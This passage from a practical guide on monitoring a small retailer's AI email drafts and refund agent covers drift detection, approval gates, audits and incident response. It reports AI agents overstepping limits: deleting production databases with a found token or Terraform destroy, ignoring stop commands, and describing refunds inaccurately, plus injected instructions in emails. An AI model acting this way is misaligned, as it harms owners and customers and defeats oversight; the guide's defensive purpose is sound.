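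But every number in that test was prime. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that GPT-4 had mainly changed its usual guess from "prime" to "not prime", which is a change in behaviour rather than a lost ability. After adding numbers that were not prime, Chen and colleagues reported a smaller fall, from 84% to 51%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly also fell, from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) adds that the versions were openly different, so the study did not uncover a secret change. A test set made up only of late returns could mislead a retailer in the same way, because a new model that refused every return would get a perfect score.

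### Running the set, with repeats

The shop should run the set before every change to the prompt, the model or a policy file. It should also run the set on a schedule to find changes it didn't make. Weekly runs are practical if software does most of the checking.

Some vendors let customers adjust a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. Lowering it reduces the variation between drafts of the same reply, though Commey notes that answers can vary slightly even at a temperature of zero. Anthropic has removed the setting from the newest version of its API, and in older versions its recent models accept only the default value.

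The employee can therefore run each case three times and pass it if at least two of the three drafts are right. If the system answers an email correctly 90% of the time, that case passes in 97% of tests. She should still count the three drafts as one case, because repeating an email doesn't test how the system handles other emails.

Reading 300 drafts at three minutes each would take 15 hours, so software looks for the agreed facts, the AI judge checks the rest, and the employee reads only the cases whose result has changed. As with the anchor set, two runs on the same day show how much results vary by chance. If five cases switch between right and wrong across those two runs, a few switches after an update may also be due to chance.

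It also helps to run the set twice, once with the saved documents and once with the live search index. If drafts are wrong only with the live index, the employee should check the search tool before the model.

### Comparing two versions case by case

Suppose the vendor announces a new model, and the shop runs its 100 cases on both versions. The old one gets 96 right and the new one 91:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
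|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 89 | 7 | 96 |
| Old version wrong | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

As with the paired job applications, only the nine cases with different results help to show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of these would be like a coin toss. The chance of seven or more heads in nine tosses is

(36 + 9 + 1) ÷ 512 = 0.09

where 36, 9 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get exactly seven, eight and nine heads. An equally uneven split in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the p-value is twice this, about 0.18. The test has not established that the new version is worse. With nine differing cases, the split would have to be eight to one or more uneven to pass the usual 5% threshold.

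It also has not established that the new version is as good. If the new version turns 7% of cases from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, a set of 100 cases will reach the 5% significance threshold only about one time in four. Commey's rough guide for detecting a five-point difference is 400 to 600 cases per version. Running the same cases through both versions reduces this to about 300 here, which is still three times what the retailer has.

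Reading the seven newly wrong drafts takes only about 20 minutes and is worthwhile whatever the p-value. If the errors have nothing in common, and most disappear when the employee runs the drafts again, chance is a plausible explanation. If five of the drafts miscount the days since delivery every time, she has found a specific fault and can try to correct it in the prompt. A single draft that reveals another customer's address is reason enough not to switch.

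Switching to a worse version would also usually cost more than waiting. Five more errors per 100 live drafts would mean 100 more wrong drafts a month, costing 6,000 euros. Keeping the pinned version for another two weeks while the employee investigates usually costs nothing, unless its retirement date is close.

### Prompt changes that help one task and harm another

The firm's own prompt edits need the same test. Commey tried several additions on two small language models, with 30 cases per task. One addition was the list of generic rules already mentioned, appended to the request. Another was a longer set of standing instructions, meant as an all-round improvement. The table shows how many cases passed every check:

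| Task and model | Original prompt | Generic rules added | New standing instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data, Llama 3 | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Extracting data, Qwen 2.5 | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Answering from documents, Llama 3 | 19 | 22 | 16 |
| Answering from documents, Qwen 2.5 | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Following instructions, Llama 3 | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Following instructions, Qwen 2.5 | 20 | 17 | 19 |

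With the same generic rules, Qwen lost 17 cases on answering from documents and gained 18 on data extraction. A firm that tested its new prompt only on data extraction would have adopted it and made its answers from documents worse. Commey also tried guidance written to avoid conflicts with each task's requirements, but Qwen's score on documents still fell from 26 to 21.

The smaller differences could easily be chance, since Commey ran each case only once. The checks on document answers looked for source markers and expected words, so a failed case did not necessarily contain a false statement. The gains in extraction are partly due to a weak starting prompt, which often produced data in a format the software could not read. Larger models may react differently. Still, the fall from 26 to 9 is too large to be chance, and the retailer's prompt, like the one tested, has to serve several tasks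 at once.

The employee should therefore change one thing at a time, run the whole set, and compare results by topic as well as in total. She should also keep her own copy of the old prompt in case the shop needs to go back to it, because the vendor may shut down the service that stores it. OpenAI, for example, set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for both its prompt storage service and its evaluation tool.

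### When the set gets old or leaks into the prompt

Like the anchor set, a reference set goes out of date when the shop's policies or its customers' questions change. If each case is labeled with the policy it depends on, the employee can find the affected cases in minutes and update both the answer and the saved policy. She can also replace about 20 cases a year with recent ones, and run the old and new sets side by side once so that she doesn't mistake a change in the cases for a change in the system.

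Leakage means the system gets a case right because it has already seen the answer. The employee might paste a past failure into the prompt as an example, or reword the prompt until all 100 cases pass. Leakage can also happen through the search index if the helpdesk program stores old emails with their corrected replies and retrieves them as examples for new drafts. The system would then answer the test email correctly by copying the stored reply, but make the same mistake with the next customer.

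To guard against this, the employee can search the prompt and the index for distinctive phrases from the set. As with the judge's test drafts, she should also keep some cases out of the editing, for example by having her colleague hold back 30 of the 100. She can reword a few emails as a further check, since a system that really can answer a question should also answer a paraphrase of it.

### Log probability tracking

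A reference set needs agreed answers and some reading. Log probability tracking, the method that Chauvin and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs neither. It uses token probabilities, which contain more information than the chosen token, so a single request reveals a lot about the model. The method works as follows:

1. Send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, together with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Vendors that supply these return between 5 and 20.
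2. Repeat this, for example ten times, because the values vary slightly even when nobody has changed the model.
3. Do the same at a later date.
4. For each token, calculate its average value in each period and the absolute difference between the two averages. The average of these differences over all tokens is the test statistic.
5. Shuffle the 20 results into two random groups many times and recalculate the statistic each time. If very few shuffles give a value as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

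Chauvin and colleagues created a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change such methods can detect. They took five openly available models and made 58 altered versions of each by training it further on as little as one example, deleting some of its internal numbers, or adding random noise to them. The table compares three methods. AUROC here is the chance that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one, and the costs are for hourly sampling at GPT-4.1 prices.

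| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing the text of answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference in accuracy between the first two could be chance, but the difference in cost is enormous. (The 14 cents pay for one request an hour, so collecting two groups of ten takes 20 hours.)

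Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (each one provider's access point for one model) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or roughly one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights are public, so several companies can host them. They found none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

No provider confirmed any of the changes. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspicions. Two did not reply and two would not give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The alarm limit was high, at 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average, so the count probably leaves out many smaller changes.

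Many firms can't use the method because they don't receive the probabilities it requires. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from more than 60 providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) supplied them. A shop that rents a helpdesk program is unlikely to receive them. The method also can't detect changes to the shop's own prompt or search index, because sending only an "x" bypasses both.

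### B3IT, which needs only the text

Chauvin and colleagues (2026) developed a method that does not need probabilities, called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). It looks for short prompts where two words are almost equally likely to begin the model's answer. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the more likely word, but when two are nearly tied, tiny variations in the calculation determine which one appears. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, so one of the words stops appearing in the answers.

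To find such prompts, the software sends many very short inputs three times each at zero temperature and keeps five whose answers varied. It sends each of these another 50 times to record how often each answer normally appears. At every later check, it sends each prompt three times and compares the answers with that record. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, all three responses will match by chance one time in four, but this will happen for all five such prompts at once only about one time in a thousand.

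On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year with hourly checks. The best earlier method that used only text cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. Chauvin and colleagues found suitable prompts for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One of these changes matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model. A customer who had pinned the old model by name would have received answers from the new one.

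B3IT as Chauvin and colleagues designed it needs a temperature of zero, which recent Claude models no longer accept. It also requires a short program, and many small firms have no one who can write and maintain it. For those firms, running the reference set weekly is probably a better use of time.

Both methods can detect that something has changed, but not whether the answers have become worse. In one of the 37 suspected changes from the first study, the probabilities stayed the same and only the spelling of the tokens changed, which was probably harmless. Another alarm might mean that the vendor has corrected a fault. After an alarm, the retailer should run its reference set that day and read the drafts whose results differ.

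## Monitoring AI agents that take actions

Until now the retailer's system has only written drafts. An agent is an AI system that carries out several steps and uses tools to do things such as send email or edit records. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation's survey suggests that few small firms use agents.

Suppose the retailer lets an agent handle its 200 refund requests a month. For each, the agent finds the order, checks the delivery date, compares it with the returns policy, calculates the amount, instructs the payment provider and writes to the customer. If a draft wrongly promises a refund, an employee may still notice before the shop pays it, but the agent pays immediately. Each step also depends on the earlier ones, so if the agent opens the wrong order, it can apply the policy correctly and still pay the wrong person.

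An agent's final message can look right even when its action was wrong. For example, an agent may write "We have refunded 45 euros for your shirt" when it has paid the refund twice or not at all. Chatrath and colleagues therefore record an agent's tool use and the changes it makes, so that a firm can require these and the answer to be correct before it counts a case as successful.

### How errors add up over several steps

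If each step works 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that 20 steps all work is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. Raising this to 95% would require each step to work 99.7% of the time. The refund agent has only six steps, and 0.99⁶ is 94%, so about 12 of its 200 cases a month would contain at least one faulty step.

The 82% figure is based on independent errors, but errors tend to occur together. An agent that opens the wrong order will probably get the amount wrong too. With a 1% failure rate per step, the share of 20-step cases without a fault can range from 80%, if no case contains more than one fault, to 99%, if all the faults fall in the same 1% of cases. The 82% figure is therefore close to the worst case.

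A faulty step doesn't always spoil the result, since an agent may notice an error message and try again. But retrying can also do harm, such as when the payment provider is slow to confirm a refund and the agent sends it a second time. The shop should therefore measure how many whole cases end correctly, rather than multiply estimates for each step. It can also give the model fewer steps by having ordinary code check the deadline, calculate the amount and send the payment. If the model handles only two steps, about four cases a month contain a faulty step, instead of 12.

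### What the refund agent may do

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that sorts actions by how easily the firm can undo them and how much damage they could do. The software first blocks everything on a list of barred actions, then allows everything on a list of safe ones, and sends the rest to a person. The retailer's lists might look like this:

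| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read an order or the policy, write a draft | Free | Changes nothing |
| Refund up to 50 euros to the original card, after the warehouse has scanned the item | Free | Small loss if wrong |
| Refund more than 50 euros, or without a returned item | Approval | Larger loss, hard to recover |
| Refund the same order a second time | Approval | Could be a repeated payment |
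| Cancel an order or change an address | Approval | Impossible to undo once the parcel has left |
| Refund more than the customer paid, or to another account | Barred | No legitimate case |
| Delete records, export customer data, email many customers at once | Barred | Severe and hard to undo |
| Change its own limits or permissions | Barred | Would undo every other rule |

The software checks whether an action is blocked before it checks whether the amount is small enough to go through without approval, so it stops even a 20-euro refund if the money would go to a stranger's account. Any action the shop forgot to list goes to an employee.

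The cost threshold for review, above which approving a refund would pay for itself, would be about 71 euros if 6% of refunds were wrong by the full amount and the approver caught 70% of those errors. The shop has measured neither rate for the agent, so it starts with a stricter limit of 50 euros.

The agent also needs limits on its total spending. Suppose that 150 refunds a month fall under the free rule and average 30 euros each, which comes to 150 euros a day. A daily cap of 400 euros and 20 refunds leaves room for a busy Monday. Without a cap, an agent stuck in a loop, refunding 30 euros every ten seconds, would pay out 10,800 euros in an hour.

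A delay can make some actions reversible. If the software holds refunds until five o'clock, an employee can check the list and cancel one before it is paid. Customers hardly notice the wait.

### Limits that do not depend on the model

The shop could write all these rules into the agent's prompt, but a prompt only makes the right behaviour more likely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several ways a coding agent can go wrong. It may go beyond its task while trying to help, for example by using a password it found. It may misjudge how much an action will affect. It may also follow instructions that an outsider has planted in text it reads, which is a particular risk for a refund agent because anyone can email it.

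Software that the model can't change should therefore enforce the limits. The payment provider may offer suitable settings. If not, a small program can hold the payment key, receive the agent's requests, and refuse any that break a rule. It would refuse a 500-euro refund that exceeded the limit, whatever led the model to request it.

The owner can use a test account to find out where a vendor's product enforces its limits. She removes the limit from the prompt and asks the agent for a 60-euro refund without approval. If the payment goes through, the limit existed only in the prompt.

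The agent should also have its own login for each program, with only the permissions it needs. It can read orders and request refunds, but it can't export the customer list. Nobody should store other passwords where the agent can read them.

### Two firms that lost their databases

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent working in the company's test environment ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. To do this, it used an access token, a kind of password for software, that it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent deleted the volume with a single command, which took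 nine seconds and required no confirmation.

The volume held both the live data and the backups, and the most recent backup elsewhere was three months old. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The agent's instructions had forbidden destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane gives a lot of weight to a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to a question. The recorded command is much better evidence of what the agent did.

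Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway, the hosting company, later recovered all the data. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion command sent by software took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the same delay to such commands, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict the token, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but admits that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

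Other customers could not count on getting deleted data back. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted 11 days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that volumes deleted this way were permanently lost.

The second case happened in February 2026 at DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. Fortune (2026) reported that its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using the agent Claude Code to update a website. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, explains that he managed his servers with Terraform, which creates and deletes them according to a stored list. The list was still on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing servers as missing and began to create duplicates.

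Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old list to the new computer. The agent loaded the list, wrote that it would use Terraform's "destroy" command, and deleted everything on it, including a database with two and a half years of students' work and its automatic backups. Grigorev had seen the message and let the command run because it sounded logical.

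Amazon, which hosted the servers, found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it after 24 hours. To get a quick answer, he had to buy a support plan that added about 10% to his bill. He now keeps separate backups, restores one every night to check that it works, and runs destructive commands himself.

Both firms had backups that the same command could delete. The retailer should copy its orders and customer records every night to storage that requires a login the agent doesn't have. Twice a year, an employee should restore a copy and open a few orders.

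### A stop switch

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting emails from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. A stop switch therefore has to cut off the agent's access to payments, email and the order system, because the agent may not obey a message telling it to stop. Preferably, the switch is one button that any employee may press.

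The shop should test the switch before the agent goes live by pressing it and checking that a test refund fails. The software should then list unfinished cases, such as a customer who received a refund but no email.

### How people approve agents' actions

Developers of coding agents have the most data on approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

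Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to replace most approvals with an automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't risking their own code, so they may have been less careful than a shop employee paying out the shop's money. Still, the test was much like a real approval queue in that it put one dangerous request among many harmless ones.

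In two other experiments, harmful or unrequested actions were far more common, and people still approved many of them:

| Study | Who approved | Share of bad actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers of a coding agent | 86% |
| Yan | 34 people outside the software industry | 40% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 55% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect shown | 20 volunteers | 24% |

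Yan's participants supervised a simulated assistant that carried out 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Some of the seven were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport, but 12 of the 34 people in the first group also let the assistant read their private messages. A second group of 35 could set rules in advance, and they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. This group allowed 60% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the first group. Some people in the second group joined later and weren't randomly assigned, so the comparison isn't perfect. Choosing "ask me" postpones the decision, so the retailer should bar an action outright if the answer would always be no.

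Many users let agents act without approving each action. The Decoder, citing an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and in 31 the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

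### What the approver should see

The last two rows of the table come from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They studied actions that look harmless alone but complete something the user has forbidden, such as sending an approved recipient a file that the agent had filled with confidential data several steps earlier. Four groups of 20 people each saw a different screen:

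- With only a short description of the next action, people approved 55.0% of the harmful requests.
- With the exact details, such as the file and recipient, they approved 43.3%.
- With the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well, they approved 32.5%.
- With the same facts arranged around one statement of the combined effect, they approved 24.2%.

The difference between the last two could be chance, so the better supported finding is that people need to see the instruction and the history. With the fullest screen, the typical decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds, and people approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (86% instead of 92%).

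At the retailer, three refunds of 45 euros on one order might each look normal. The approval screen should therefore show something like "Customer asks to return one shirt. Third refund on this order. Total would be 135 of the 140 euros paid. Items returned: one." Software should fill in these lines from the order and payment records, not from the agent's description. If the amount changes after approval, the agent has to ask for approval again.

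*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes approval screens that also let people edit an action, so an employee could correct the amount instead of rejecting the refund. For rejections, Salerno, Gao and colleagues recommend separating a "no" to one action from a "no" to the whole approach in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Otherwise, the agent might attempt to reach the same result another way. The retailer can add a rule that passes a case to an employee after two rejections.

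Fewer requests should also help. If 40 of the 200 cases need approval, that is about two requests per working day, far fewer than the 50 per session at which Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing.

### Comparing the agent's actions with what really happened

To audit an agent, the shop needs the customer's request, the record of every command the agent sent, and the present state of the payment and order systems. One case might look like this:

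| Source | Content |
|---|---|
| Customer's email | Asks to return one shirt, price 45 euros |
| Agent's message | "We have refunded 45 euros" |
| Record of steps | Two refund commands of 45 euros, the first with no reply |
| Payment provider | Two payments of 45 euros |

An employee who read only the email and the message would mark this case as correct. The record of steps suggests that the shop paid twice, and the payment provider's data confirms it.

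Software can compare most of these records every night:

1. Start with the payments. For each refund, look for a customer's request, a returned item or an approval, and the right amount.
2. Start again with the messages. For each customer whom the agent promised a refund, check that exactly one payment exists.
3. List everything else that the agent's login changed, such as addresses or order notes, and flag any change that no request explains.

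The second check is necessary because a refund that was never issued doesn't appear among the payments. The third check finds actions that nobody thought to look for.

Matching records can't show whether the customer wanted an exchange instead of a refund. To check this, the employee reads 30 randomly chosen cases a month from beginning to end. At five minutes each, this takes two and a half hours. She notes beside each action which request or shop rule authorized it, and she reads the agent's explanation last.

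Anthropic has some evidence for this order. Its automatic checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. When Anthropic added both, the checker became worse at spotting actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Even without this extra information, an early version missed 17% of 52 real cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. The retailer's employee could make the same mistake with a customer's "please just sort this out".

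The owner can also use the audit to decide when to relax a limit. The number of approvals is a poor guide because, as Salerno and colleagues warn, repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. If the employee has read 180 random cases over six months without finding a wrong refund, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 1.7%. The owner could then raise the free limit from 50 to 75 euros and audit refunds between those amounts separately for the first few months.

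## Responding to a failed check, and dividing the hours

An audit with eight errors, a changed result in the reference set or a refund that nobody can explain is a reason to act, and what the shop does in the next few hours largely determines how many customers a fault affects. Software helps less at this stage. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that monitoring tools mostly automate collecting data, detecting problems and reporting them. People still do much of the investigating and repairing.

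### The order of work

Public bodies have written procedures that a shop can shorten. ODGA's *AI Incident Response Playbook Template*, by the data governance office of the U.S. state of Virginia, gives state agencies one hour to report a problem and stop serious harm, four hours to contain it, and up to 48 hours to notify the people affected. Agencies then have five working days to investigate, ten to correct the damage and 20 to review what they learned. The template divides this work among eight roles, including a lawyer and a press officer. In a 12-person shop, two people can follow much the same order:

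1. Confirm the alarm on fresh cases.
2. Limit the harm.
3. Find the past replies that the fault affected.
4. Correct them and tell the customers.
5. Find the cause.
6. Repair it and test the repair.
7. Add the failures to the reference set.

If a draft could injure someone or expose personal data, the employee limits the harm before she confirms anything.

To confirm a complaint about one reply, she reads the ten latest replies on the same subject. An audit with eight errors is harder to confirm. If most of the eight have the same cause, she has found the fault. If they have nothing in common, she reads 50 new drafts and counts only the errors in those. One error or none suggests a false alarm, because that would happen only 8% of the time if the error rate had doubled to 8%. Four or more errors suggest a real decline, although this also happens 14% of the time at the normal rate of 4%.

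The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, advises firms to stop ongoing harm first and to choose measures they can reverse. The table assumes that an employee takes six minutes to write a reply from scratch and that the shop answers 95 emails per working day, 12 of them about returns.

| Measure | When it fits | Staff time per working day |
|---|---|---|
| Review every draft on one topic | The fault affects only that topic, and reviewers know the right answer | 50 minutes for returns |
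| Write the replies on that topic by hand | The drafts are too poor to correct | 70 minutes for returns |
| Go back to an earlier prompt or model | The fault began with a change to one of them | A few minutes |
| Review every draft | Nobody knows which drafts are affected | Over 6 hours |
| Switch the system off | The harm could be severe, and reviewers might miss it | 9.5 hours |

The shop also has to decide in advance who may take these measures. The employee who monitors the system will sometimes be ill or on holiday, and a colleague who has to reach the owner first may lose a day. A workable rule is that anyone may hold drafts or switch the system off, but only the owner or one named deputy may switch it back on or promise compensation. One page should list the owner's and deputy's phone numbers, the vendor's support contact and where to find the switch in the software. Somebody other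 than the usual employee should try the switch twice a year.

### One case: the old returns period

For example, when the customer complains on Monday 19 October that the warehouse refused to take back the jacket, the employee reads the ten latest replies about return deadlines. All ten give the old limit of 30 days instead of the current 14, so she sets a trigger that holds every draft about returns.

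The fault can't have begun before 1 September, when the shop shortened the returns period. The log shows that the system has used the March policy file ever since, so the fault has lasted seven weeks. Customers who ordered before 1 September bought under the old terms, so 30 days was probably still right for them.

When nobody knows the date of the change, the employee can read the replies from the middle of the period, then repeat the check on the earlier half if they are wrong or the later half if they are right. Six steps are enough to narrow 48 days to one. This works only when the fault affects nearly every reply on the topic.

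The shop has sent about 3,200 replies since 1 September, and 400 of them used the March file. The employee searches the final texts rather than the drafts, because a reviewer may have corrected some. She finds "30 days" in 64 of the 400. Four of these went to customers who had ordered before September, which leaves 60 wrong replies. She runs the same search on the other 2,800 replies and finds nothing about returns.

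A reply can promise a late return without including a number, so she reads a random 100 of the 336 remaining replies that used the file. Six are wrong. That suggests about 20 of the 336 are wrong, with a 95% interval of 10 to 39, and that her search missed roughly a quarter of all the wrong replies.

All six are versions of "yes, you can still send it back", written to customers who asked between 15 and 30 days after delivery. The order records show 45 more such customers among the 236 replies she hasn't read. She reads those 45 and finds 13 more errors, for a total of 79. Her sample also included 81 replies to customers who asked outside that period, and none was wrong. By the rule of three, at most about seven of the 191 replies still unread are wrong. She has spent three and a half hours checking 209 replies for a single fact, at a minute each.

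The 79 customers don't all need an email:

| Situation on 19 October | Customers | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| The warehouse refused the return | 6 | Apologizes and pays the refund the same day |
| 30 days since delivery have not passed | 41 | Explains the mistake and keeps to the 30 days |
| The shop accepted the return, or 30 days have passed and the customer sent nothing back | 32 | Nothing |

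Only one of the six had complained. For 15 of the 41, the real limit of 14 days has not yet passed, so the shop could correct the date. But the owner decides to keep the promise to all of them, since a separate email to 15 people would prevent very few late returns. She also tells the warehouse to accept returns for 30 days on any order delivered by 19 October if the customer says the shop promised this. That covers the few customers the search may have missed.

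ODGA's checklist for such messages asks for a plain account of what happened, what the organization is doing about it and whom to contact. The shop's email can be short:

> On 6 October we told you that you could return your shoes within 30 days. That was our mistake. Our limit is now 14 days, but we will keep to what we wrote, so you can return them until 28 October. If you reply to this email, Anna will answer any questions.

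If the fault had exposed personal data, the shop would also have to check whether it must report this to the data protection authority, which the GDPR generally requires within 72 hours.

The immediate cause was an old file, but replacing it isn't enough. The person who changed the policy on the website didn't know that the AI had its own copy, so the same thing could happen with the next change. The shop therefore adds a line to its policy template listing every place a copy is stored. The IAPP advises looking for related errors and for other systems that depend on the faulty part. The shop's AI judge had passed the drafts because it was reading the same old file.

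After replacing the file for both, the employee runs the reference set. Some of its agreed answers still say 30 days, so she corrects those as well. She then adds three cases: a return after ten days, which the system should accept; one after 20 days, which it should refuse; and one after 20 days on an order from August, which it should accept. She continues to hold drafts about returns until ten in a row are right. Ten is enough because this fault affected nearly every answer about deadlines, though it would be far too few for an occasional fault.

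Evidence from AI agents supports turning each failure into a lasting check. *AIR* (2026) describes an incident response system that writes a new safety rule after each incident. When the researchers switched off this step, incidents recurred significantly more often. Letting the agent repair the damage by itself, without a set procedure, also worked substantially worse. The retailer's equivalent is to search every future draft about returns for "30 days".

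### Setting alarm levels in advance

An employee who sees a bad number in a busy week will be tempted to wait for the next one. The shop can avoid this by writing down beforehand what level calls for action, and by when:

| Signal | Level | Action | Deadline | Basis of the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical error | One, in any draft or reply | Hold drafts of that kind and search the log | Same day | Cost: one could cost 5,000 euros |
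| Seeded errors | Reviewers catch ten or fewer of 20 | Change the review screen and seed again | One month | Cost: review may not pay for itself |
| Monthly audit | Eight or more errors in 100 drafts | Look for a shared cause, then read 50 new drafts | Three working days | Probability: a false alarm about every 21 months |
| Reference set | Six cases newly wrong and none newly right | Read the six and go back to the earlier version if possible | Same day | Probability: so uneven a split happens by chance about 3% of the time |
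| Repeat contacts | More than 140 a month | Read 20 of the replies | One week | Probability: about 3% of normal months |
| Topic mix | Population stability index above 0.1 | Read 20 emails on the topic that grew | Next audit | Convention |
| Length of drafts | The monthly average changes by a fifth | Run the reference set | One week | Convention |

The levels based on cost change with the shop's figures. If errors became twice as expensive, review would pay for itself at half the catch rate. The levels based on probability depend on the normal error rate and the number of drafts, so an audit of 50 drafts needs a different limit. The last two rows have no such basis, so the shop can change them freely. After a year, it can count how often each alarm went off and how often someone then found a fault, and relax the levels for alarms that never led to one.

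Official thresholds can be conventions too. ODGA counts an incident as critical if it exposes the personal data of at least 100 people to an unauthorized AI system, and as medium if it exposes the data of fewer than ten. The retailer treats a single leaked address as critical, but under ODGA's rule it is a medium incident.

The deadlines are also conventions, but the cost of waiting can help in setting them. If the error rate doubles, the shop produces 80 extra wrong drafts a month, which would cost about 160 euros a day if nobody caught any. Three days of delay would cost nearly 500 euros, and three weeks over 3,000.

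Counting errors alone would probably not have alerted the shop that replies were giving the old returns period. Fifty wrong answers a month on top of the usual 80 raise the error rate from 4% to 6.5%, and at that rate an audit finds eight or more errors only about a third of the time. But September's audit had a 92% chance of including at least one of those fifty answers. If the checker had compared it with the new policy, she would have recognized the fault in early October, about two weeks before the complaint. The shop should therefore also search the log on the day the checker finds any reply that contradicts a recently changed policy, whatever the error count.

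### Dividing 26 hours a month

The table divides the retailer's six hours a week and shows what changes at two and at ten:

| Work | 2 hours a week | 6 hours a week | 10 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered review | 6 hours (90 drafts) | 20 hours (300 drafts) | 32 hours (480 drafts) |
| Random audit | 2 hours (40 drafts) | 5 hours (100 drafts) | 5 hours (100 drafts) |
| Reference set and alarms | 40 minutes, one run a month | 1 hour, weekly runs | 1.5 hours, weekly runs |
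| Seeded errors | None | Twice a year, instead of half an audit | 2.3 hours (20 drafts) |
| Second grader | None | Only for disputed drafts | 1 hour (20 drafts) |
| Sample of one slice | None | When an audit raises a suspicion | 1.5 hours (30 drafts) |
| Total per month | 8.7 hours | 26 hours | 43.3 hours |

With two hours a week, the shop can't even review the 110 drafts a month that involve money, health, legal effect or a step it can't undo. It should use the AI for fewer replies, for example by having employees write every reply about an injury or a legal threat themselves. It should keep the small audit, since triggers and complaints miss many errors. The forty drafts in the audit contain only one or two errors on average, so the employee combines three months of results before judging the error rate.

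With ten hours a week, employees can review all 480 drafts that set off a trigger. The extra 180 are the least valuable to review, so the shop may gain more from measuring what share of errors its reviewers catch than from reading the last few dozen.

A real incident doesn't fit into one hour. The returns case took three and a half hours of reading, and the emails, the repair and the tests could bring it to six. The shop shouldn't take this time from triggered review. If reviewers catch 35 errors in 20 hours, each hour of review prevents errors worth 105 euros and costs 45 euros in wages, so paying for overtime is cheaper than cutting review.

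### When monitoring costs more than the AI saves

At six minutes of writing per reply, the AI saves the retailer 4.50 euros of wages each time. Against that, the 45 wrong replies a month that get past triggers and reviewers cost 1.35 euros per reply when spread over all 2,000, and triggered review costs 45 cents. That leaves 2.70 euros. The audit, the reference set and the alarms take six hours, or 270 euros, however many emails arrive. The AI therefore has to draft at least

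270 ÷ 2.70 = 100 replies a month

before it saves anything. If employees could write a reply in three minutes, the saving per reply would fall to 45 cents and the shop would need 600 replies. Software fees raise both figures. Employees' own mistakes lower them, because some of the errors would have happened without the AI.

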